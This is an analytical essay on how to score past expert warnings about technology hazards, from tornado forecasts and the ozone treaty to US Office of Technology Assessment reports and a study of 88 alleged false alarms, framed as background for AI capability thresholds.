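# False alarms and missed alarms in forecasts of technology hazards, and what they imply for AI capability thresholds

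## How a past warning is scored

A hazard forecast is a dated, public statement by experts that a technology will, or will not, cause a stated harm. Reactor engineers have published estimates of how often a core would melt. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Programmers warned in the 1990s that computers would misread the year 2000 (Y2K). Enough time has passed to check many of these forecasts against events. Governments and companies still base rules on such forecasts, most recently for artificial intelligence.

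An AI capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as real help with building a biological weapon, at which its developer has committed to add safeguards or stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments". Both kinds of forecasting error matter for a threshold, because a false alarm can lead to needless restrictions on a useful model, while a missed alarm can allow severe harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

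### Four outcomes and three rates

Meteorologists have been grading yes-or-no forecasts since at least the 1880s, and their methods carry over to other fields with little change. The basic tool, described in the meteorologists' guide *Forecast verification*, is a table with the forecast down one side and the outcome along the top. Suppose 100 new technologies appear and 10 prove harmful. Experts warn about 30, including 8 of the harmful ones.

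| | Harm came | No harm came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts warned** | 8 hits | 22 false alarms | 30 |
| **Experts did not warn** | 2 missed alarms | 68 correct all-clears | 70 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A hit is a warning followed by the harm it described. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that did not occur and would not have occurred even if people had taken no precautions. The European Environment Agency uses a stricter definition of a false positive. A missed alarm is a harm that occurred after experts had failed to warn of it, denied it, or rated it much too unlikely or too small. A correct all-clear is a forecast of safety that proved right.

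Three rates come out of the table:

- miss rate = missed alarms ÷ (hits + missed alarms) = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct all-clears) = 22 ÷ 90 = 24%
- false alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 22 ÷ 30 = 73%

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless technologies that drew a warning, while the false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that proved false. A critic could cite the ratio to call these experts alarmist, since almost three in four of their warnings were false. A defender could answer, with equally correct figures, that they issued no warning about three quarters of the harmless technologies and did warn about eight of the ten dangerous ones.

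Warnings can still be useful when the ratio is high. In this example, a technology has a 10% chance overall of proving harmful, which is the base rate. The chance is 8 in 30, or 27%, if experts warned about it and 2 in 70, or about 3%, if they didn't. Most of the warnings are wrong, but a technology that drew one is about nine times as likely to do harm as one that didn't.

The ratio also depends heavily on how rare the harm is. If only 10 technologies in 1,000 prove harmful, forecasters with the same miss rate and false alarm rate as before will catch 8 and raise about 242 false alarms, so the ratio is 97%. Experts on rare catastrophes will therefore look like alarmists by this measure even when their judgement is no worse than anyone else's.

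In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the totals as 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 missed tornadoes and 2,680 correct all-clears. Finley's false alarm ratio was 72%, almost the same as in the invented example, yet his false alarm rate was only 2.6%. He missed 45% of the tornadoes. Finley preferred to quote overall accuracy, which was 96.6% on these numbers, until a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Overall accuracy is close to useless for rare harms because correct all-clears make up nearly all of the total.

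The two false alarm measures have such similar names that specialists mix them up. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) reported a national "false alarm rate" of 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, but that figure was the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, which is the false alarm ratio. Two years later, *Weather and Forecasting* printed a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?". Readers cannot interpret a claim that experts have "a 76% false alarm rate" unless they know what the 76% is a share of.

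Whether false alarms or missed events deserve more weight depends on the consequences of each. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where forecasters may be justified in deliberately over-warning and accepting the false alarms if the consequences of a missed event are serious enough.

### The all-clears that nobody writes down

Finley's false alarm rate can be calculated only because he recorded a forecast for every region, whether or not he expected a tornado. Technology has no such record, because nobody documents that a harmless product like the ballpoint pen caused no catastrophe. The bottom right-hand cell includes both the cases where experts correctly said "this is safe" and every harmless thing on which no expert commented. NSSL, the US severe storms laboratory, defines the cell the same way for weather.

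Even modern tornado warning records lack a count of correct all-clears. Glahn (2005), of the US National Weather Service, observed that the table of warnings and outcomes "is not complete", because there is no record of how often forecasters decide against a warning. The usual scores don't use this count. Brooks, whose analysis Glahn was answering, had estimated it by assuming that tornadoes occur in one of every ten difficult situations. Glahn objected that the conclusions then depend on that assumption and on an undefined line between difficult and easy situations. Other researchers had counted one forecast every ten minutes whenever radar showed storm tops above 40,000 feet, or one per hour for each square of a grid. Each method gives a different number of correct all-clears for the same weather.

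The choice is even wider for technologies, since the internet could count as one technology or fifty. If the invented example keeps its 8 hits, 22 false alarms and 2 missed alarms, the false alarm rate is 69% with 10 correct all-clears, 24% with 68 and about 2% with 978. A list of famous cases includes almost no correct all-clears, so it generally cannot yield a false alarm rate, and any author who derives one from it has in effect chosen the rate.

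The false alarm ratio and the miss rate don't need the missing cell, but they have a milder form of the same problem. After a disaster, investigators look for people who predicted it. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, there is usually no inquiry, and people forget the warning unless it was very prominent. The search for evidence can also favour the forecaster. Glahn noted that weather offices search harder for evidence of a tornado where they had expected one, and toxicologists and security researchers probably do the same for the harms they predict.

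### When people act on the warning

A tornado forecast cannot change the tornado, but a warning about a technology can lead people to change the technology. If the change prevents the harm, the warning looks mistaken. The prevented-harm problem is the difficulty of telling a false alarm from a true warning that people acted on in time. The best-known dispute of this kind is over Y2K.

Successful prevention can change both error rates substantially. Suppose that 6 of the 22 false alarms above were real dangers that engineers removed after the warning. The false alarm ratio then drops from 73% to 53%, and the miss rate drops from 20% to 12.5% because there were 16 dangerous technologies rather than 10. But anyone whose warning failed can say that precautions prevented the harm. Since that argument fits any outcome, a claim of prevention needs separate evidence, and there are three ways to look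 for it.

One way to score a past warning is to find places that faced the same danger and took no precautions. The warning was sound if those places suffered harm, and the precautions taken elsewhere were probably unnecessary if they didn't. This comparison is easy to make and often persuasive, but it has two weaknesses. Those places may have skipped precautions because they were less exposed to the danger. They may also have benefited from other people's work, as when a software company repairs a fault and ships the repair to every customer, including those who never worried about it.

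This comparison cannot be made for the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light, because every country shares it. After the 1974 proposal about CFCs, the unexpected discovery of heavy ozone loss over Antarctica in the mid-1980s helped bring about the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits production of ozone-destroying gases. To estimate the treaty's effect, atmospheric scientists have used the second method, which is to model what would have happened had nobody acted. Their "world avoided" computer simulations are the most developed example of this method.

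Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, modelled the atmosphere's chemistry, sunlight and winds in a world where production of ozone-depleting gases kept growing by 3% a year. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years. Summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes by 2060.

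The assumed growth rate is plausible, because actual growth in the 1970s and 1980s was 3.7 to 4% a year, according to *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues, 2019). The assumption that nobody would have reacted is weaker. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues, 2015) calls it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have kept growing to the middle of the century without some policy action, given the mounting damage people would have seen. The 67% figure is therefore what the treaty prevented only if the alternative was eighty years of inaction.

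Chipperfield and colleagues ran a chemical model twice through the actual weather of 1979 to 2013, once with measured concentrations of ozone-depleting gases and once with 3% annual growth after 1987, as if there had been no treaty. The first run closely reproduced the observed ozone, which gives some reason to trust the second. In the second run, the Antarctic hole was 40% larger by 2013. An ozone hole is usually defined as an area with less than 220 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. In the cold spring of 2011, the observed Arctic minimum was about 230, but the second run put it below 120. Without the treaty, ultraviolet at ground level would have been 8 to 12% higher in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand.

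McKenzie and colleagues added measurements of ultraviolet radiation. Two separate models implied that without the treaty the UV index at mid-latitudes would have risen by about 20% between the early 1990s and the late 2010s. Instruments at clean-air sites recorded essentially no change over the last twenty years or so. The measurements confirm that UV did not follow the no-treaty projection, but they can't show that the projection was right. The two checks are also less independent than they look, because Newman and Oman are among the co-authors and one of the models is theirs. Still, the evidence that the treaty prevented a substantial loss is about as strong as evidence for a counterfactual can be.

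The case that the ozone treaty prevented harm gets weaker with each step away from the chemistry. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion* cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That estimate depends on assumptions about gases, ozone and sunlight, and about how people not yet born will behave in the sun. The ozone hole still opens every southern spring. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that it reached 10.5 million square miles in September 2026, the largest in a decade, although the long-term recovery remains on track. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to 1980 levels around 2066.

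Few technologies involve chemistry this well understood. Where nobody can build a credible model, it helps to separate the warning into its claims. Most hazard forecasts contain up to three: that the harm will become possible (the ability claim), that it will happen (the event claim), and how large it will be (the size claim). Precautions usually prevent the event but not the ability, so a laboratory can still test the ability claim. If a researcher says that an intruder could take over a certain machine, one successful demonstration confirms it, even if no criminal ever tries.

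The ozone case shows why the parts of a warning need to be scored separately. Laboratory work and atmospheric measurements have confirmed that CFCs can destroy ozone, so the ability claim of 1974 was right. Ozone loss then began, as predicted. The record on the size of the loss is mixed. The Antarctic hole was deeper than researchers expected, but the loss of two thirds of the whole ozone layer has occurred only in computer simulations.

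### Rules for the verdicts

A forecast qualifies for scoring if it has a date and recognised experts published it at the time. Recognised experts are people with a record in the field or a body whose job is to assess the danger. The date stops anyone from moving the deadline, and the publication requirement excludes predictions revealed only after the accident. Expert reassurances count on the same terms as expert warnings, because a list of warnings alone would omit cases where experts denied a real danger.

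Each claim gets one of four scores: too high, too low, about right, or cannot be scored. A false alarm is too high, and a missed alarm is too low. A true warning that people acted on in time is about right if a comparison, a model, or a test of the relevant ability supports the claim that the harm would have happened otherwise. A full verdict includes who forecast what and when, what happened, what people did to prevent the harm, and the score for each claim.

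A probability can be judged too high or too low only against many trials, such as the thousands of years of operation added up across all the world's reactors. An expert who gave a disaster a one in ten chance was not wrong just because it did not occur. Similarly, a decade without an accident is little evidence for or against a forecast of one accident every thousand years.

"Cannot be scored" is a valid verdict and will be a common one. It applies when the forecast was too vague to be proved wrong, when its deadline has not passed, or when people took precautions and no evidence can separate their effect from luck.

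## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

The Office of Technology Assessment was a research agency that advised the US Congress on the likely effects of new technologies. Congress founded it in October 1972, after years of complaints that lawmakers had to trust the executive branch's technical claims. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that year that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". Under its founding law, the office was to provide early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms, so its job included forecasting hazards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents before it closed.

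A typical Office of Technology Assessment study began with a request from a congressional committee. Two House committees requested *Oil and Gas Technologies for the Arctic and Deepwater* (1985). The staff held workshops, hired contractors and consulted an advisory panel. The director of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution chaired the panel, and its members included a Shell vice president, the head of Exxon's shipping company and a lawyer from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. A board of senators and representatives from both parties oversaw the office.

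Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during a wider effort to shrink the government. The main argument for closing it was that other agencies already did the same work. Critics had also called its reports slow, costly or biased. None of the complaints that the Congressional Research Service lists is about whether the office's warnings had come true. The law that set up the office is still in force. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget for the year included no money for it.

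### Why its reports are hard to score

The office wrote for people who had to vote, so it set out options. In 1985, for example, it told Congress that lawmakers could respond to offshore oil spills by funding more research, starting a programme of equipment tests, or setting performance standards for the industry's clean-up. For each option, it stated the step Congress would have to take. Later events can't make these options true or false, as they can a forecast.

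The predictions that accompany the options are often too vague to check. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a shortage of federal funds "may result in" inadequate rig inspections, which is consistent with any outcome. It described the risk of a catastrophic offshore spill as "believed to be low" without giving a number, a time period or whose belief this was.

Admirers of the office sometimes list reports that look prophetic in hindsight. Such lists are selected evidence, picked from hundreds of documents after the event. Only a score for every forecast, or for a random sample, could give the office a hit rate. Its reports on saccharin, deepwater drilling, oil spills and missile defence are far too few for that, though three of them contain claims definite enough to test. (The office also assessed engineered organisms in 1988, anthrax attacks in 1993 and network security in 1994,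 and those forecasts belong to the histories of their own fields.)

### Saccharin

Saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on sale in the United States in 1977, when the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it from food. The agency had little choice, because a 1958 law known as the Delaney clause forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however useful it is. Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether animal tests could predict human cancer, and how large the risk from saccharin was.

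The office relied mainly on three independent experiments in which rats ate large amounts of saccharin over long periods and developed significantly more bladder cancer than usual. Studies of people and earlier experiments had been too insensitive to detect the effect. The office also commissioned twelve quick laboratory tests for genetic damage. The laboratories completed ten, and pure saccharin caused mutations in three of them, which left it unclear whether saccharin damages DNA directly. On this evidence the office called saccharin a potential cause of cancer in humans. It declined to estimate how many cancers saccharin might cause, because it thought no available method could turn results from rats into a reliable number for people.

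The office's inference from rats to people turned out to be weak. It had treated animal tests as valid and reliable predictors of human cancer, as was usual at the time. Later research found that very large doses of sodium saccharin cause a gritty solid containing calcium phosphate to form in rats' urine. The grit injures the bladder lining, and the lining's cells multiply to repair it. When this goes on for most of a rat's life, the extra cell division raises the chance of a tumour. Human urine has a different make-up, with much less protein, and the solid doesn't form in people who use saccharin as a sweetener. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program, which compiles the federal list of carcinogens, removed saccharin from it.

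Precautions can't explain why the harm did not appear, because Congress blocked the ban in November 1977 and required a warning label instead. Americans went on consuming saccharin in large amounts, and later studies of people found no clear increase in bladder cancer. A very small risk can't be excluded, but on current evidence the ability claim, that saccharin can cause cancer in humans, was too high. The office avoided a further error about the size of the risk by refusing to give a number.

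The case also shows a limit of laboratory evidence about hazards. The rat experiments were sound, and other laboratories repeated them. They showed that the substance could cause harm, but in an animal and at a dose that did not represent people drinking diet soda.

### Deepwater drilling

On 20 April 2010, a well under the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, releasing oil and gas uncontrollably. The explosion killed eleven people, and the rig sank. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010) estimates that about 4.9 million barrels had come out of the well by mid-July.

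A quarter of a century earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had named catastrophic rig accidents as "the greatest concern" in Arctic and deep waters. It had in mind recent disasters such as the sinking of the *Alexander Kielland*, a floating hotel, which killed 123 people in the North Sea in 1980. The US-registered rig *Ocean Ranger* sank off eastern Canada in 1982, killing 84. The Coast Guard had not formally inspected the *Ocean Ranger* after December 1979, even though the rig's certificate expired two years later. Nobody on board had more than a rudimentary understanding of the system that kept the rig level.

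The office found the same weaknesses across the industry. No rule required companies to submit an integrated safety plan covering equipment, drills, evacuation and the chain of command. The Coast Guard lacked the money for all its required inspections. Budget cuts had almost eliminated the main safety research programme of the Minerals Management Service, the lead regulator. The office listed storms, structural failures and capsizings before blowouts as causes of rig losses.

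But the Office of Technology Assessment also judged that offshore safety appeared equal to or better than that of comparable industries on land. In 1983 offshore drilling had 4.2 injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, against 10.36 for drilling on land. Both figures came from a trade association whose statistics, as the office itself pointed out, left out catastrophic accidents. The rate of injuries such as falls and crushed hands is almost no help in estimating how often a rig will explode.

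The chapter on the environment has the same mixture of comfort and alarm. The industry had a good record of preventing spills, the office wrote, and no drilling or production spill in US waters since 1969 had been as large as that year's blowout off Santa Barbara, California. It then reproduced the regulator's own forecast. From past experience, the Minerals Management Service expected 1.76 spills of at least 10,000 barrels for every billion barrels produced and transported, including 0.44 from platforms. If such spills occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one per billion barrels is:

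- from all sources: 1 − e^(−1.76) = 83%
- from platforms alone: 1 − e^(−0.44) = 36%

The regulator accordingly rated the chance of a spill during the life of each leased area as very high. This is consistent with a "low" risk of catastrophe, because 10,000 barrels is about one five-hundredth of the amount released from the *Deepwater Horizon* well. But nobody had attached a number to the catastrophic case. To illustrate a bad blowout, the office cited an estimate that a well in the Arctic's Beaufort Sea could release 500,000 barrels if it flowed uncontrolled for a year. In 2010, the *Deepwater Horizon* well released nearly ten times as much in twelve weeks.

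The comparison is a little unfair, since the estimate concerned a different sea and different rock. But there was already a much closer precedent, the 1979 blowout of the Ixtoc 1 well in Mexican waters of the same gulf. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Coping With an Oiled Sea* (1990) lists the loss as 139 to 428 million gallons, or 3.3 to 10.2 million barrels. In 1985 the office mentioned Ixtoc mainly as a reason for public anxiety.

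President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in January 2011 that the disaster was preventable and its root causes systemic, according to Scientific American's *Safety First*. One of its main conclusions, quoted in Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, was that identifiable mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean revealed failures of risk management serious enough to put the whole industry's safety culture in doubt. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission demanded a fundamental transformation of that culture.

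The commission's criticism of the regulator resembles what the office had written in 1985. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports the commission's finding that the Minerals Management Service lacked the resources, technical expertise and rules to make drilling safe. The commission added that the agency had a conflict of interest, because it collected the government's income from drilling and so had a reason to promote drilling. The government made comprehensive safety management programmes compulsory offshore only after the disaster.

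The office was therefore roughly right that a catastrophic accident could happen and about where oversight was weak. Its claim that the risk was "believed to be low" cannot be scored, because it specified neither a period nor a number of wells. One enormous spill in 25 years of American drilling is compatible with both a low risk per well and a risk much too high to accept. The office did not estimate how large a spill in the Gulf would be.

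### Cleaning up oil at sea

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 10.8 million gallons of oil. Two members of Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment how well the country could respond to such spills, and its 1990 answer was unusually easy to test. The office wrote that crews had rarely recovered more than 10 to 15% of the oil from a large spill, and that even with better technology they were unlikely to recover half the oil from a typical one. Crews recovered less than 10% in several well-documented tanker spills on the open ocean, and probably 6 to 8% after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

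The reasons are mostly physical. A spill of that size can cover six square miles of calm water within twelve hours. The US Navy's entire stock of floating barrier, or boom, would barely have surrounded it. Booms generally stop working in waves above six feet or currents above one knot, as do skimmers, which lift oil off the surface. Rough water also turns the oil into a thick emulsion that has several times its original volume and is hard to pump.

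Several specialists at a workshop the office held in August 1989 were more hopeful and thought that the best technology might hypothetically recover more than 30% of the oil. The oil industry proposed a chain of regional centres and claimed that each could fight a spill of about nine million gallons. The office expected it to become feasible to do "much better" than in the past, though it saw no technical breakthrough coming.

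The *Deepwater Horizon* spill provided the test. The official oil budget, published in the Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Federal Interagency Group Issues Peer-Reviewed 'Oil Budget' Technical Documentation* (2010), shows what happened to the oil in the short term, as shares of all the oil that left the well. The last column of the table below recalculates these as shares of only the oil that reached the sea.

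| Fate of the oil | Share of all oil from the well | Share of oil that entered the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Captured at the well | 17% | – |
| Skimmed | 3% | 3.6% |
| Burned | 5% | 6.0% |
| Dispersed with chemicals | 16% | 19.3% |
| Dispersed naturally | 13% | 15.7% |
| Evaporated or dissolved | 23% | 27.7% |
| Other, including oil still afloat or ashore | 23% | 27.7% |

Skimmers collected less than 4% of the oil that entered the sea, and skimming and burning together removed less than 10%. Adding the captured oil to the skimmed oil gives 20%, which is above the office's historical range, but the Federal Interagency Solutions Group subtracts the captured oil before calculating anything else because it went from the wellhead into ships and never reached open water.

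The skimming figure may be somewhat low, because the scientists made cautious assumptions about how much of the recovered liquid was oil. The true figure would have to be about three times as high to reach even the bottom half of the office's 10 to 15% range. The 2010 blowout was also not an especially harsh test. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment had said that blowouts are in some ways easier to clean up than tanker spills, since crews know where the oil is coming from and it arrives more slowly and in a fresher state. It also reported that the regulator was studying a ship that would collect oil from a blowing well on the seabed, using a device like one used at Ixtoc. In 2010, capture at the well collected more than five times as much oil as skimming.

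The forecast of limited recovery was about right, although that judgment rests on one very large spill. Nobody has tested the ceiling of one half, because it applied to improved technology and little of it had arrived. The commission complained, in a passage that Scientific American quotes, of "the same blunt response technologies" twenty years after the *Exxon Valdez*. In 1990 Congress passed a law that required double hulls on tankers and plans for responding to spills. Double hulls can stop oil from escaping, but they don't help anyone pick it up, so they don't affect how we judge the recovery forecast.

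### Missile defence software

President Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would look for a way to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would have needed computers to tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads within minutes, during an attack that might involve thousands of missiles. In a 1988 report, the office warned that there was a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Programmers usually find the remaining faults in a large system by using it, but they could not test this one under the conditions of a full nuclear war.

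The government abandoned the plan in the early 1990s without building the system. The warning applied only if the system was built, so it could not prove to be either a hit or a false alarm. Indirect evidence doesn't help much in judging it. Other large programs have failed on first use, which makes the warning plausible, but none had a comparable task. Laboratories could test individual parts, but the office was concerned with how the whole system would behave under attack. The United States has since deployed defences against small numbers of missiles, but their successes and failures in trials are weak evidence of how a shield against thousands would perform.

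The office's forecast cannot be scored because there is no outcome to check it against, even though the argument was good and many software engineers agreed with it.

### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1977 | Saccharin is a potential cause of human cancer; no estimate of how many cases | Research showed that the rat tumours do not carry over to people; saccharin left the US carcinogen list in 2000 | Warning labels, but no ban | Ability: too high. Event and size: no claim |
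| Office of Technology Assessment, 1985 | Catastrophic rig accidents are the greatest concern in Arctic and deep waters; the risk of a catastrophic spill is "believed to be low" | *Deepwater Horizon* killed eleven people in 2010, and about 4.9 million barrels left the well | Some rules and inspections, which the 2010 inquiry found inadequate | Ability: about right. Event: cannot be scored. Size: no claim for the Gulf |
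| Office of Technology Assessment, 1990 | Large spills will happen again; recovery of even half the oil from a typical one is unlikely | Skimmers recovered under 4% of the *Deepwater Horizon* oil that entered the sea | Double hulls and response plans, but little improvement in clean-up equipment | Event: about right. Size: about right, on one large test |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | Missile defence software could well fail catastrophically in its first battle | The government never built the system | Cancellation of the plan | Ability and event: cannot be scored. Size: no separate claim |

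## Health and environmental hazards: 88 alleged false alarms

The largest attempt to count false alarms grew out of an argument about the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious suspected hazard before scientists are sure of it. Critics said the principle would produce many rules against dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a hazard was a false alarm, and found the claim justified in four. Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the European Environment Agency in 2013, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, and still counted four.

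### Sorting the accusations

The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books. The final list cites Lieberman and Kwon's 1998 collection of health scares for 28 of the 88, and a 2001 book by the commentator Steven Milloy for 15. It also cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the sociologist Allan Mazur for seven each.

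A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a label or a restriction, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Ordering more research did not count as acting. Hansen and Tickner took the term "high confidence" from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which used it for confidence of 67 to 95%. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for reviews by national agencies, and used journal articles only if neither existed. If expert panels disagreed about a risk, Hansen and Tickner usually rejected the claim that it was a false positive.

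| Category | Meaning | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided ("the jury is still out") | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | 36.4% | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | There is a hazard, and people or nature meet it | 28 | 31.8% | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Regulators took no action | 11 | 12.5% | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at one harm and left out others | 7 | 8.0% | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
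| Risk trade-off | Acting against one risk could create another | 6 | 6.8% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | Regulators acted, and the risk was not real | 4 | 4.5% | Saccharin |

The risks that Hansen and Tickner classed as "real" varied greatly in size. Wildavsky and others had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops or lakes. In 1996 a federal research programme reported no known damage to most forests, but found harm to sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations in the eastern United States. Hansen and Tickner called the risk real because of this harm. The finding supports the claim that acid rain can damage forests, but a warning of widespread forest death could still have been greatly exaggerated.

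Nitrites show why the trade-off cases are hard to score. They stop the bacterium that causes botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, from growing, but in the body they can also form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. American regulators kept nitrites legal. In 1978 they required bacon makers to use less and to add a relative of vitamin C that blocks the reaction. Within a year nearly all bacon was free of confirmable nitrosamines. Lieberman and Kwon listed nitrites among the greatest unfounded scares of recent times, although the chemistry behind the warning was sound and the remedy was cheap.

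The saccharin warning label of 1977 is one of the four confirmed false positives. Another dates from 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture decided that extra maize should be planted because it expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy a large part of the harvest. The blight did return, but it did much less damage than in 1970, probably because the weather had changed.

The third case is food irradiation, which uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon because a review had found problems in animals fed irradiated food, including fewer surviving young. The agency approved no further uses until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review concluded in 1981 that food treated with doses below 10 kilograys was safe to eat.

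The evidence behind that verdict had gaps. The Food and Drug Administration judged only five of more than 400 toxicology studies good enough to support safety on their own. Researchers tried to build in a safety margin by feeding animals heavily irradiated food, but the animals refused to eat it. Hansen and Tickner limited their verdict to consumers because they found no similar evidence about the workers who would run the equipment.

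The fourth case, the swine flu programme of 1976, was the only one in which the precautions killed people.

### Counting by other rules

A study of regulators can reasonably exclude alarms that led to no regulation, but a study of forecasts has less reason to, since a warning can be false whether or not a government acts on it. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in *The Lancet*, based on 12 children, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the paper's authors withdrew their support for the findings in 2004. Health agencies recommended the vaccine throughout, so the case is an "unregulated alarm" in the table above. By the definitions used for forecasts, the paper was a false alarm and the agencies gave a correct all-clear. The alarm still led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated.

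The share of false alarms changes a great deal with the treatment of the unregulated and undecided cases:

| Counting rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original definition | 4 | 88 | 4.5% |
| Add all 11 unregulated alarms | 15 | 88 | 17% |
| Add them, and leave out the 32 undecided cases | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Add them, and compare only with the 28 real risks | 15 | 43 | 35% |
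| Add them, and assume every undecided risk is unreal | 47 | 88 | 53% |

At most fifteen of the alarms have already been refuted, because an alarm classed as "unregulated" may still have been well founded. That group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. The last row is also an extreme, because the undecided cases include BSE, or mad cow disease, and few scientists now doubt that people have died from eating infected beef.

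The undecided group is so large partly because harmlessness is hard to prove. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Mobile phones are a typical undecided case. Most reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted found no harm from less than ten years of use but recommended longer studies, because cancers can take decades to appear. Even a false alarm of this kind can therefore remain unresolved for a generation.

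The 4.5% measures how often the critics' accusations of false alarm met a strict standard. None of Milloy's 15 accusations met it, and six of them concerned hazards, including radon gas in houses, that turned out to be real risks by Hansen and Tickner's criteria. None of the percentages is a false alarm ratio, because the critics who supplied the 88 cases were looking for bad warnings. They had no reason to list famous hazards that everyone accepts, which raises the share of false alarms, and they missed scares too small or too brief to get into a book, which lowers it.

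### The critics and the reply

Wildavsky, Mazur and the other critics argue that an unnecessary rule deprives people of something useful, and that fear of imaginary risks holds back innovation. Hansen and Tickner answer that the four mistaken precautions cost mainly money, that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, and that even a mistaken rule can stimulate research. The swine flu programme, for example, left the United States with a national disease surveillance system.

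Parts of this answer are weak. Saccharin remained under official suspicion for 23 years, and the approval of irradiated spices came about 15 years after the withdrawal of irradiated bacon. The research that followed a mistaken rule also cannot show that the rule was good for innovation, because nobody has a list of the products it prevented.

Hansen and Tickner also suspect that some of the accusations of false alarm were a tactic. Leaked documents show that companies recruited scientists and media experts to dispute hazards whether or not the hazards were real. This could explain why so many of the accusations failed, but each still has to be judged on its evidence.

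The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the sharpest criticism of the method in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He called the project an excellent idea but argued that its criteria labelled highly uncertain risks as "real". Regulators often set exposure estimates high to be safe, and the study treated some of these estimates as true values. It also treated ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Cox wrote that even a risk that did not exist could count as real by such criteria.

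Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and say that they published their categories so that others could repeat the work. They remain confident in the main result because there are many cases, but a large number of cases does not help if the same bias affects all of them. Still, Cox's objection supports the critics less than it first appears to, because doubting that a risk is real is different from being highly confident that it is absent. Accepting the objection would move most of the disputed cases to "undecided", which would leave fewer proven hazards on the list but not add many proven false alarms.

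### Two volumes of missed alarms

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, but they have no proper count of false negatives. Their chapter appeared in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The first volume, from 2001, had 14 case studies, all of false negatives. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable.

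For the second volume, the editors chose topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. They invited authors who had already studied each hazard extensively. The opening part has one chapter on false positives and nine on false negatives, including lead in petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. This is a reasonable way to learn from disasters, but because the editors decided the proportions, they are not evidence of how common each error is.

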